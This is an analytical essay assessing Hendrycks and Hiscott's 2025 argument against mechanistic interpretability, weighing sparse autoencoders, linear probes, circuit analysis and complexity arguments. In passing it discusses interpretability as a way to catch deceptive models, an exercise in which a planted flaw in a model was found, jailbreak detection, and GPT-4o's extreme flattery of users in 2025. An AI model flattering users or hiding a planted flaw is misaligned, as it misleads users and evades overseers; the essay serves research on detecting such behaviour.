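# Hendrycks and Hiscott's critique of mechanistic interpretability

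## The essay, its occasion and the terms it uses

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to reverse-engineer a trained neural network into parts and steps a person can follow. Such a network learns its rules from data and stores them as billions of numbers, and even its makers cannot tell from those numbers why it gave a particular answer. Researchers hope that understanding the parts would let them catch a model deceiving its users or find a dangerous flaw before release. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading AI companies, both run teams for this work.

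Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) published the essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* in the online publication AI Frontiers on 15 May 2025. They argue that AI models are complex systems, that tracing their smallest parts is unlikely to give people a usable understanding of them, and that more than a decade of attempts has yielded almost nothing. They think research should start from higher-level patterns instead. They say those who fund and direct AI research should "scale down the resources" they give mechanistic interpretability, and anyone planning for AI safety "should assume it will not work out".

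The second half is more demanding than the first. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't specify current or appropriate spending on the field, and they allow some exploration to continue, so a modest cut would technically satisfy them. But they consider a safety plan flawed if it needs mechanistic interpretability to succeed by some later date. Their subtitle, which states that the field "has failed to provide insight into AI behavior", is blunter than the theoretical half of the essay, which mostly uses hedged phrases such as "may be intractable" and "seems unlikely".

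### The authors and the outlet

Dan Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher who founded and directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He is known in the field for MMLU, a widely used test of language models. In 2023 he became safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. He receives a symbolic $1 salary and no equity from xAI, according to a biography from SCAI (2025), a Singapore conference on AI. Laura Hiscott is a staff writer at AI Frontiers who studied physics and was reviews and careers editor of Physics World in 2021–2022.

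AI Frontiers describes itself as a platform for expert debate on the impacts of AI, supported by the Center for AI Safety. According to his author page on the site, Hendrycks is the editor-in-chief and his Center "funds this publication". The site still labels the essay "Guest Commentary", which is odd for a piece by its editor-in-chief. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but they do mean that publication there is no sign of outside review. Hendrycks also works on representation engineering, the alternative the essay recommends.

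### The terms, with one example

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "How do I get into my neighbour's flat without a key?" A well-behaved model should detect that this may be a request for help with a burglary.

The model converts the text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers each layer computes are its activations, and they differ from one request to the next. The model's weights, which were fixed by training, determine how each layer's activations are computed from the previous layer's. At a given layer, the activations for one piece of text form a list, or vector, a = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ). A neuron is one entry in that list. Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), uses the same definition.

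A single neuron rarely becomes active only for harmful requests. The same neuron may respond to burglary, recipes and closing brackets, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company's researchers found most neurons in language models were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". He attributes this to models spreading each concept over many neurons, which lets them represent more concepts than they have neurons.

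Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this is about entering a home". In practice, researchers look for a feature as a direction d in the space of activations, and gauge its presence in a request with the product d·a, where a is the vector of activations. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable task. In the burglary example, "entering a home" and "without the owner's consent" might jointly activate "harmful request", which activates "refuse". That example is invented, but Amodei reports a real one with a similar structure. When Anthropic's model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

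A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding features without knowing in advance what they are. It is a second network, and its training teaches it to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction the SAE has learned, and each f is the strength of that feature in the request at hand. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one request. People or another AI system then name each feature by looking at what activates it. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe this as compressing the activations, which can mislead because there are usually many more possible features than neurons, and only the number active at one time is small. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei suspects that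 even a small model holds a billion or more concepts.

To build a linear probe, a researcher first picks a property, such as whether a request is harmful. The researcher then collects requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, records the model's activations a on each, and fits a vector w and a constant c so that w·a + c is positive for the harmful ones. The resulting probe takes little compute, but it detects only one property and doesn't explain how the model reached its judgement. For that reason Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, doesn't count probes as interpretability when people use them only to classify. Researchers at DeepMind compared SAEs with linear probes at detecting harmful intent, and the probes did better. If probes count as interpretability, one branch of the field beat another, but if they don't, as Marks holds, the result suggests that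 this task didn't require interpretability.

The essay mainly contrasts mechanistic interpretability, which works from the bottom up, with top-down research. Bottom-up research on the burglary request would identify the neurons and features involved, then the circuits joining them, and keep combining pieces until they explained the refusal. Top-down research would compare the model's whole pattern of activity on many harmful and harmless requests, find what distinguishes the two groups, and go into finer detail only as needed. Hendrycks's textbook makes the same distinction and treats saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter to a model, as a separate approach. The essay uses the term "mechanistic interpretability" more loosely and includes the failure of saliency maps in its case against the field.

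### March and April 2025

Two announcements prompted the essay, and they pointed in opposite directions.

In March 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported on its attempts to put SAEs to practical use. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", partly because of the comparison with linear probes. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, though they would keep the technique as one tool among others. In the discussion that followed, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, added that other practical tests had also failed, that SAEs had shown several technical defects, and that their few successes seemed "niche and contrived".

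Amodei's essay came out the next month. He wanted a check-up for AI models, comparable to a medical scan, that would have a high probability of revealing tendencies to deceive or seek power, as well as weaknesses that let users "jailbreak" a model, or trick it past its safeguards. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability becomes a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's own goal was interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei considered the work urgent because he thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, and he urged DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field. He acknowledged that Anthropic had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, out of what he expected to be millions.

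Hendrycks and Hiscott mention only the longer horizon. The 2027 goal would have suited their argument better because it is nearer and easier to hold Anthropic to. They also use Amodei's medical comparison against him. An MRI scanner shows blood flow and the brain areas associated with a task, but it cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron, so an "MRI for AI" sounds to them like a top-down instrument. This is a fair description of scanners, but Amodei had asked for something more capable than a hospital MRI, one that "would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model".

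The essay exists in two copies, both dated 15 May 2025, whose first sentences report the DeepMind news differently. The copy on the main AI Frontiers site says that DeepMind researchers "were deprioritizing work on sparse autoencoders", which it calls their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability. The newsletter copy says that Google DeepMind "was deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability". Both copies later identify sparse autoencoders as what DeepMind had deprioritized.

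The main-site wording is the accurate one. Smith and colleagues called interpreting the concepts in a model's activations "a crucial problem" and listed the interpretability projects they meant to take up next, including the study of models that other researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. A reader of the newsletter copy would think that a leading laboratory had given up on the field, which would strongly support the essay's conclusion. In fact, one team had lost faith in one method, and a person can fully accept that and still think the field worth funding. Later events do not make the newsletter sentence accurate either. The team did eventually move away from complete reverse-engineering, but *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) appeared in December, more than six months after the essay, and described the move as a change in how the team does interpretability.

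### An older critique

The essay has two authors but uses the first person singular in the sentence "I have been pointing out limitations in interpretability for years". Hendrycks's earlier writing supports this. In June 2022 he and Thomas Woodside published a survey of research areas that might reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently cripples its prospects. The survey (Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open problems in AI X-Risk [PAIS #5]*) gave each area one to three dots for importance, neglectedness (how few people work on it) and tractability (how readily work on it yields progress).

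They gave transparency, their word for making the inner workings of models understandable, three dots for importance and one each for neglectedness and tractability. It was the only one of the twelve areas with the lowest mark on both. Adversarial robustness, another crowded field, got two dots for tractability. Their reasons were that transparency already had plenty of money and a large community, and that it had "been struggling to find a solid line of attack throughout its existence". The category is wider than mechanistic interpretability, although they noted that most transparency work at the time was bottom-up.

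Woodside and Hendrycks wrote that the field had missed goals it set itself, such as finding special functionality that another person had implanted in a model. That example is now dated, because in April 2025 Amodei reported an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools. The success is weaker evidence for interpretability than it looks, since searching the model's training data by meaning, without looking inside the network, also worked well. Marks, who took part in the research, says so himself.

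Much of the 2025 essay's supporting material already appears in the 2022 survey by Woodside and Hendrycks. Under the heading "Criticisms", the survey includes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's line that "we know more than we can tell" and a passage from Bob Rehder of New York University on how looking for explanations can make learners overlook exceptions. Woodside and Hendrycks say in the introduction that they "don't necessarily agree with all of the critiques" they list, so the survey does not show that Hendrycks held every one of these views in 2022. They speak for themselves in a different part of the entry, where they quote the statistician Leo Breiman as saying that accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict" in prediction. The entry's dot ratings are also their own judgement. By 2025 Hendrycks was using all three sources to argue in his own name.

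### What would count as success

Whether the field has failed depends on what it was supposed to deliver. Woodside and Hendrycks set a demanding standard, that good transparency tools would let a person predict how a model will behave in various situations "without testing it". Someone who had studied the chatbot with such tools could predict whether it would still refuse the burglary question in Welsh, or inside a story about a locksmith. Labeling a neuron does not meet that standard, and neither does a linear probe that scores well on familiar requests, unless it also scores well on unfamiliar ones.

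Hendrycks's textbook sets another standard for transparency in its chapter on safety engineering. Transparency is one of the chapter's eight principles of safe design, and it means that "people know enough about a system to interact with it safely". A pilot, for example, should know how the autopilot works, how to switch it on and how to override it. The book's companion page, *Safe Design Principles*, gives the example of cabin crew who know the code that opens the cockpit door when the pilot stops answering. The crew need to know the code and when to use it, but not how the lock works.

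Much mechanistic detail is unnecessary by the operator's standard. But the two standards are closer for AI models, because the textbook says operators should "anticipate situations in which systems might make poor or deceptive decisions", which requires prediction. A top-down method also has to help operators make these predictions.

Others in the dispute ask for less. Smith and colleagues think a decent approximation of a model's computation may be enough to debug strange failures or detect deception. Amodei's goal for 2027 is to detect most problems, which would still leave some undetected. Hendrycks and Hiscott would ask about those, because they expect the danger to lie in the unusual cases that a simplified account leaves out.

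## The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott give two kinds of reason for expecting mechanistic interpretability to fail. One is its record. The other is conceptual, and would be grounds for doubt even if nobody had tried yet. In the AI Frontiers essay they run the conceptual points together over a few paragraphs, but four premises do the work:

1. AI models are complex systems, and scientists understand such systems best by studying them at a higher level than their smallest parts.
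2. People cannot fully explain their own decisions, so nobody should expect a full explanation of a model of similar complexity.
3. A model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills about a kilobyte.
4. A short explanation leaves out the unusual cases, which is where the risks often lie.

Hendrycks and Hiscott say only that these ideas "offer some intuition" about the field's prospects, so it would be unfair to judge them as a proof.

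### 1. Complex systems and the right level

Hendrycks and Hiscott use "complex system" to mean a system with huge numbers of components and countless weak, nonlinear connections between them. Such systems have emergent properties, which appear only when enough components interact, as a traffic jam forms only when there are enough cars. Scientists who study these systems tend to work at the level where such properties appear. Meteorologists don't trace air molecules, and few psychologists add up each neuron's contribution to a thought.

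The 2022 survey gives a reason for this. Woodside and Hendrycks list five assumptions, which they take from Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents. Anyone who divides a system into parts, analyses them separately and combines the results assumes, often wrongly, that:

- separating the parts does not distort the system's properties;
- each part operates independently;
- a part acts the same way alone as it does in the whole;
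- there are no feedback loops or nonlinear interactions among the parts;
- it is enough to examine interactions two parts at a time.

A chatbot violates several of these conditions. Its layers are nonlinear, each word it generates becomes input for the next, which creates a feedback loop, and whether it complies with a request can depend on three or four features at once. But interpretability researchers rarely study a part in isolation. They switch off or alter a component inside the running network and observe how the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes this practice as routine. It addresses the worry that parts behave differently on their own, but not the problem of interactions, since a researcher who switches off one component at a time can miss two that back each other up.

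Leveson's views also fit poorly with opposition to mechanisms as such. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) criticises the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel for claiming that sociotechnical systems "are not decomposable", and says he has misdefined both decomposition and emergence. She insists that every method of analysis needs an underlying model of how the system behaves. An engineer calculating the lift of a wing, for example, relies on the physics of flight, which describes the speed and pressure of air in bulk rather than its molecules. That physics is both a mechanism and a higher-level description, a combination for which the essay's contrast between bottom-up and top-down research leaves little room.

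The sciences that Hendrycks and Hiscott hold up as models often combine the study of components with the study of emergent behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits mechanistic explanation in medicine, physics and neuroscience with showing how components together produce emergent behaviour. On this view, emergence is something for mechanistic research to explain, rather than an obstacle to it. Williams and colleagues describe mechanisms nested inside other mechanisms. Someone studying a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event, while someone studying the cell treats it as a mechanism of opening and closing ion channels. Williams and colleagues see no reason to treat the lower mechanism as more real. In a footnote that names Hendrycks and Hiscott, they conclude that interpretability researchers can safely dismiss the charge of being "reductionist".

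I would be too generous to the field to leave it there.

The same paper criticises researchers who look for a network's "true" features, as if there were only one correct way to divide it. Sparse autoencoders with different settings split the same activations into coarser or finer features, and nobody has a principled way to choose between them. The footnote describes an attitude the field could take, but many researchers have hoped to find a single correct set of smallest parts.

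The 2022 survey adds that attempts to work up from basic mechanisms to the behaviour of a whole system have a poor track record. Anatomical mechanisms, for instance, are of limited help in predicting whether a new drug will work. The warning is fair, though drug developers still pick many candidates because they know a mechanism the drug should act on.

A year before the essay, the philosophers Kästner and Crook used the comparison with biology to support the field in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They propose that researchers study a trained network as they would an organism: break a capacity into sub-functions, assign each to a part, test the assignment by experiment, and put the parts back together. They make the complaint about missing the whole against other techniques, such as LIME, which shows which features of an input mattered to a single decision. They also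 point out that AI researchers have advantages biologists lack, since they know every weight and the training data, can perform any experiment they can think of with complete precision, and can build models that are easier to study.

Access on this scale removes the problem of measurement, but researchers still have to interpret the measurements. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the field but call neural networks "an exemplar of the pitfalls of reductionism", because people know every part and still don't understand the system. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, find that researchers in neuroscience and interpretability face the same bottlenecks when inferring mechanisms from observations. The first premise is therefore a good reason to avoid working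 neuron by neuron, but it gives no reason to stop looking for mechanisms at higher levels.

### 2. Self-knowledge and outside observers

Hendrycks and Hiscott write that drivers often struggle to explain why they chose one parking space over the one beside it. A tree may have offered shade, but usually too many subconscious factors contributed for anyone to name them. This is what Polanyi called "tacit knowledge." They conclude that if people cannot faithfully explain their own thinking, it is ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of a model's.

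The driver, however, is reporting on themselves. An observer could watch the same driver on a hundred visits, cut down the tree, move the ticket machine, and learn things the driver doesn't know. People also cannot say how their eyes and brain detect an edge, but physiologists recorded from cells and found some that respond to edges. Mechanistic interpretability likewise relies on outside observation. Anthropic's researchers traced the path from Dallas to Austin in the model's activations, so they did not have to trust the model's own account. Polanyi's point is a good reason to distrust a chatbot's explanation of its own reasoning, but mechanistic interpretability is a different method.

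A better argument would start from the limited progress outside observers have made in understanding brains. Hendrycks and Hiscott come close to this argument when they say that psychology and neuroscience are incomplete. Kästner and Crook accept that neuroscientists have no comprehensive account of the brain after decades of effort, but reply that researchers have better access to AI models than to brains. Whether that reply is good enough depends on how much of the neuroscientists' difficulty comes from poor access and how much from the brain being hard to understand even with good access, and nobody knows how much each contributes.

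One of the criticisms listed in the 2022 survey is that a person who could reliably predict someone more intelligent would have to be similarly intelligent, a problem that access could not solve. This is plausible for prediction in general. But a weak chess player who could not have predicted a grandmaster's move can often follow an explanation of it afterwards.

The essay quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. This is a reason to doubt that a short list of rules could replace a vision network. But the argument assumes that people would already have thought of any rule they can understand, and they may need to see a rule in a trained network first.

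### 3. A terabyte and a kilobyte

Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that all these arguments might come down to a trade-off between detail and brevity. Researchers want a detailed description of a huge model, and they want it short enough to grasp, ideally within a person's short-term memory. A terabyte is 10¹² bytes and a kilobyte is 10³, so the description would have to be a billion times smaller than the weights:

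10¹² ÷ 10³ = 10⁹

If a paragraph could do this, they argue, engineers could probably make the model itself "orders of magnitude more efficient".

The argument is sound for one kind of explanation, the kind that determines what the model would answer to every possible input. A paragraph that did this, with some procedure for applying it, could replace the terabyte-sized model. Even here, the ratio of a terabyte to a paragraph overstates the difficulty, because readers bring their own knowledge. "It has memorised the capitals of the American states" is a short explanation partly because it doesn't have to list them.

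Explaining one behaviour is a much smaller job than explaining the whole model. The invented account of the burglary refusal takes less than 200 bytes. It doesn't explain how the model writes a sonnet, so it could not replace the model, and the billion-to-one calculation doesn't apply to it. Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly object that it omits much of what influenced the refusal. How much that matters depends on what the account is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and note that a rough account may be enough to steer a model, whereas a guarantee about its behaviour would need a far more exact one.

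Research on InceptionV1, an image classifier, provides an example of successful compression. Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah and colleagues traced the network's detection of curves through five early layers. Detectors for small line-like patterns feed into detectors for lines and early curves, which combine into curve detectors. The researchers checked that the neurons responded to curves in general and had not merely learned a set of curved objects. One of them then set the weights of a new network by hand, using the same design, and it responded to test images much as the original did. The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, and Olah's team could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. At four bytes per parameter, that reduces 200 kilobytes to a few hundred bytes, a ratio of roughly a thousand to one. The ratio in Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay is a million times larger,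 and harmful intent is much more complex than curves.

The kilobyte is itself a strange target. No biologist keeps the whole of cell biology in short-term memory. Counting six bytes to an English word, longer explanations of a one-terabyte model would look like this:

| Length of explanation | Ratio to the weights | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobyte | 1 to 1,000,000,000 | a paragraph of 170 words |
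| 1 megabyte | 1 to 1,000,000 | a long book of 170,000 words |
| 1 gigabyte | 1 to 1,000 | 1,700 books of 100,000 words |

A book about a model would be very useful, and the essay does not argue that one is impossible. A complete account would probably take many books. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, and descriptions of one million, at 200 bytes each, would fill more than 300 books. The 2022 survey warns against assuming that a group understands the whole because each member understands one part.

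Kästner and Crook reply that nobody has to inspect all 175 billion parameters of a model like GPT-3, because patterns recur and an abstract description is often enough. An example from engineering offers some support. Leveson and her colleagues specified an aircraft collision-avoidance system with at least 10⁴⁰ states, far too many to check one by one, and could still analyse it because the specification had a mathematical foundation. But people had designed that system, and researchers have not yet found a description that permits such analysis of the structure a neural network learns without anyone designing it.

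Breiman's claim that accuracy and simplicity conflict is about choosing a model for making predictions, where a simpler one may do worse. An interpretability researcher keeps the complicated model and adds a description, so the predictions are no less accurate. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, considers a version that does apply to the field, which is that faithful explanations grow with the system until they are too complex to use. He answers that networks are closed, deterministic systems designed by humans, and that biologists are undaunted by a harder task. This is a reason to try, though he concedes that current approaches may not succeed. Networks are also only partly designed by humans, since people design the architecture and the training, and the training produces the rest.

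### 4. The cases that a summary leaves out

Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that researchers can compress a model considerably by identifying its core features, but they worry about what this leaves out. They say that much of a model's complexity handles situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and that an explanation is much less useful for safety if it fails to anticipate those situations. Rehder's remark that explanation may lead learners to "overlook exceptions" supports this indirectly. It warns about a habit of people who explain things, which researchers can guard against by deliberately looking for exceptions.

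The premise is still the most serious of the four, because it applies to partial explanations as well as complete ones. If the chatbot received a million requests a day, an explanation of the refusal circuit that held for 99 per cent of them would be wrong about 10,000, and someone trying to misuse the chatbot would look for those.

The argument from complexity also applies to top-down summaries. A pattern of activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones leaves out the details peculiar to each request. For example, a question about burglary inside a story about a locksmith may or may not produce the pattern. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that higher-level analysis is "often enough" to understand or predict a complex system, and so concede the same exceptions they hold against mechanistic work.

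The one real difference is that a pattern of activity doesn't have to fit into a kilobyte, because it can consist of thousands of numbers that nobody ever reads. A computer can apply the pattern to every request, and researchers can test it on unusual ones. But they can use a feature from a sparse autoencoder in the same way, and only testing will show how many exceptions either one misses.

Mechanistic detail can point to an exception that ordinary testing misses. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When an apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons inside the model that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and makes similar ones easy to predict. Kästner and Crook think researchers would not have foreseen the mistake from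 ordinary reliability tests, and they note that there are usually too many possible inputs to test them all. They don't establish that anyone discovered the weakness by studying the neurons, which would be a more impressive result.

Potts concedes that such insight has rarely helped with safety. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. Potts writes that he still lacks "a success story to point to". If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to fail as the stakes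 rise.

### Complete and partial understanding

Hendrycks and Hiscott say it is "just" an assumption that AI systems reason through processes people can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that this assumption is unproved, and try to state it exactly. They divide the concepts that a model uses but people don't understand into two kinds. Some are merely unfamiliar, and people could learn them. The rest are "alien concepts" that no explanation could make comprehensible. If a model uses many alien concepts and they are important to what it does, interpretability may be fundamentally flawed.

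Ayonrinde and Jaburi then distinguish two conjectures. The strong conjecture is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such a system, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. The weak conjecture is that people can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for neither, and say that a convincing case against even the weak conjecture should make researchers reconsider their field.

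The argument from complexity seriously weakens the hope of complete understanding. It rules out summarizing a whole model in a paragraph, and it makes it doubtful that one person could master a full account, which might run to hundreds of books even if C_A were empty. It doesn't show that useful partial understanding is out of reach. The proportion of a model's behaviour that people understand may not even be the right measure. Understanding a tenth of it would be valuable if that tenth included how the model decides to deceive, which people who understood nine-tenths could still miss.

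The advice to planners therefore applies only to some plans. Certifying from a model's internals alone that it contains nothing dangerous requires nearly complete understanding, which developers shouldn't count on getting. But the four premises don't rule out using interpretability alongside behavioural tests as another way to catch a deceptive model, which requires much less understanding.

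## The research record the essay cites

Hendrycks and Hiscott's other argument in the AI Frontiers essay is that the returns on interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent". They write that companies and research institutes have put talent and millions of dollars into the field for a decade and a half, and that no finding has "stood the test of time". They offer five cases as evidence.

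Whether Hendrycks and Hiscott are right depends on what counts as a return. By May 2025 interpretability researchers had learned a good deal about how networks work, but they had very rarely used that knowledge to outperform simpler methods on practical tasks. The essay's five cases mostly support this narrower complaint, but one isn't about mechanistic interpretability, and the essay gets several details of another wrong.

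### Images: feature visualization and saliency maps

To make a feature visualization, a researcher picks a neuron in an image classifier, starts from random noise, and adjusts the pixels step by step until the neuron is as active as possible. The picture is supposed to show what the neuron detects. Hendrycks and Hiscott credit the technique to 2015 work by Mordvintsev and colleagues, whose dreamlike pictures made it famous, although Erhan and colleagues had generated images this way in 2009. Hendrycks and Hiscott object that neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and that pictures that aren't cherry-picked tend to be abstract and strange.

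They illustrate this with a figure from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better…* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021), which tested the technique on people. Participants studied either synthetic pictures or ordinary photographs that strongly activated one part of a network, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. They were right 82 per cent of the time with the synthetic pictures and 92 per cent with the photographs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

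The technique did worse than a simple baseline, as the essay suggests, but it did help, which the essay doesn't mention. The baseline is also a way of interpreting a network's parts, and people who used it could usually predict what a part would respond to. The test was easy, though, because people chose between two images that produced very different activations.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether its saliency maps changed. A map that stays the same can't be showing what the network had learned. Maps from a technique called Guided Backpropagation barely changed, but some simpler maps did change and so passed the test. Hendrycks and Hiscott name Guided Backpropagation in a caption, but their main text reads as if saliency maps in general had failed. They also date the paper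 to 2020, though it came out in 2018.

Saliency maps don't belong in the argument, because they highlight pixels or words in the input without identifying any part or step inside the network. Adebayo's result is a good warning against trusting an explanation just because it looks right, but it applies to every kind of interpretability, including the top-down kind.

### The illusion in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They searched for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in its final layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences asked what a song meant. In Wikipedia passages, they opened with a date, and in novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Across four collections of text, the researchers found an average of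 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

Hendrycks and Hiscott report this correctly but leave out half of the experiment. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions, arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in the top sentences for 80 per cent of the neurons and 82 per cent of the random directions, compared with 14 per cent of the sets of sentences drawn at random. This is partly because each collection of text occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and similar sentences sit close together within that region, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction will resemble one another.

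Researchers who work top-down, studying directions that span many neurons, can therefore fall for the same illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, but they also found evidence that some directions keep their meaning throughout BERT's activation space.

### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

The essay's account of circuit analysis is the least reliable of the five. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions from Hendrycks's own MMLU test. They asked how the model gets from the text of the right answer to the letter A, B, C or D, leaving aside how it knows the answer. This step is hard enough that a model from the same family with 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 26 per cent of the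 time, about what guessing would give.

The researchers took two questions with different correct letters, copied the activations of selected components from one run of the model into the other, and checked whether the answer switched. Copying 45 components recovered most of the model's accuracy. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads (components that move information from one position in the text to another) and one block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron. The 45 are fewer than 1 per cent of these 5,200 components. Some of the heads attend to the letter beside the correct answer and copy it to the output.

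Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the 45 components as "a group of neurons", but the components were 32 attention heads and 13 whole MLP blocks. They also say the work took months. Lieberum and colleagues call it "labour intensive" but give no such figure in their main text. The essay's most damaging point, that the components did worse when the format of the task "changed just slightly", is only partly true. Replacing A, B, C and D with random capital letters made a significant difference, but changing the punctuation between the options or removing the introductory sentence did not.

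Even then, the failure was in a simplified description of the heads. Lieberum and colleagues had compressed the signals the heads use to find the right letter into three dimensions, and guessed that these stood for something like "the nth item in a list". With random letters, this description recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. That shows they had only partly understood what the heads compute, which is a different problem from having missed other parts of the model. When they tried numbers as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly.

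Lieberum and colleagues call their own findings "mixed results", which is also the essay's overall verdict. Their methods worked on a model about 600 times larger than the version of GPT-2 in which earlier researchers had traced a grammatical circuit, but the researchers explained only the last part of one narrow skill. Hendrycks and Hiscott missed the passage that would have best supported their argument. When Lieberum and colleagues tried to write out the attention heads' behaviour as a short computer program, they had to trade faithfulness to the model against ease of understanding, as the compression argument predicts.

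### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

The essay's criticism of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is better supported. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, they should already help with some task that people care about for its own sake. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model.

Their 4,046 training examples combined harmful and harmless requests from two public datasets. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and made others harmless by asking only for something like the text's word count. They tested the probes on 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which came from other sources and included jailbreaks absent from the training data.

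An ordinary linear probe, which reads every number in a layer's activations, was nearly perfect on both the familiar and the unfamiliar examples. A probe limited to about 20 SAE features did well on familiar examples but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected it to do better than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar examples, since it would have less room to pick up chance patterns in the training data. They suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too few conversations, but further training on conversations closed only about half the gap.

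It is unclear why the SAEs lost. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE could be working properly while the linear probe draws on a mixture of many concepts. Or the model may represent it as a single concept that the SAE failed to learn. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not have outperformed the probe, and Smith and colleagues acknowledged that they had become less sure what a perfect SAE should do.

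The SAEs did help expose a flaw in the training data. One of the best features for separating the two training sets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. A probe could therefore have scored well by detecting punctuation. Smith and colleagues cleaned the data, which made the comparison harder for the SAEs, because the linear probe that beat them was trained on the cleaned version. The researchers thought they might have found the flaw without SAEs, given more time.

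They called the probing results disheartening, but said those results alone would not have changed their plans if there had not been similar failures elsewhere. They concluded that SAEs were "not likely to be a gamechanger any time soon", and perhaps never would be. They were still excited about using SAEs to investigate mysterious failures.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a broader study by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), supports DeepMind's result. They compared probes on 113 datasets, with tasks as varied as spotting front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They picked whichever of five standard methods did best on validation data, then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final results. On average it didn't, even when examples were scarce or one class was rare. SAE probes beat the standard methods on 2.2 per cent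 of the datasets.

One of their failures shows how a tidy label can mislead. A feature that seemed to mean "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, it scored 0.64, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. This is the kind of exception that Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about, and it is a better example than most of theirs.

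Kantamneni and colleagues say they don't consider their work a "wholesale critique" of SAEs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two aren't fully independent. But Kantamneni and colleagues tested so many tasks that an unlucky choice of task can no longer explain the poor results.

### Two results the essay leaves out

Anthropic published two studies in March 2025, two months before the essay, that Hendrycks and Hiscott don't discuss. Both deserved an answer.

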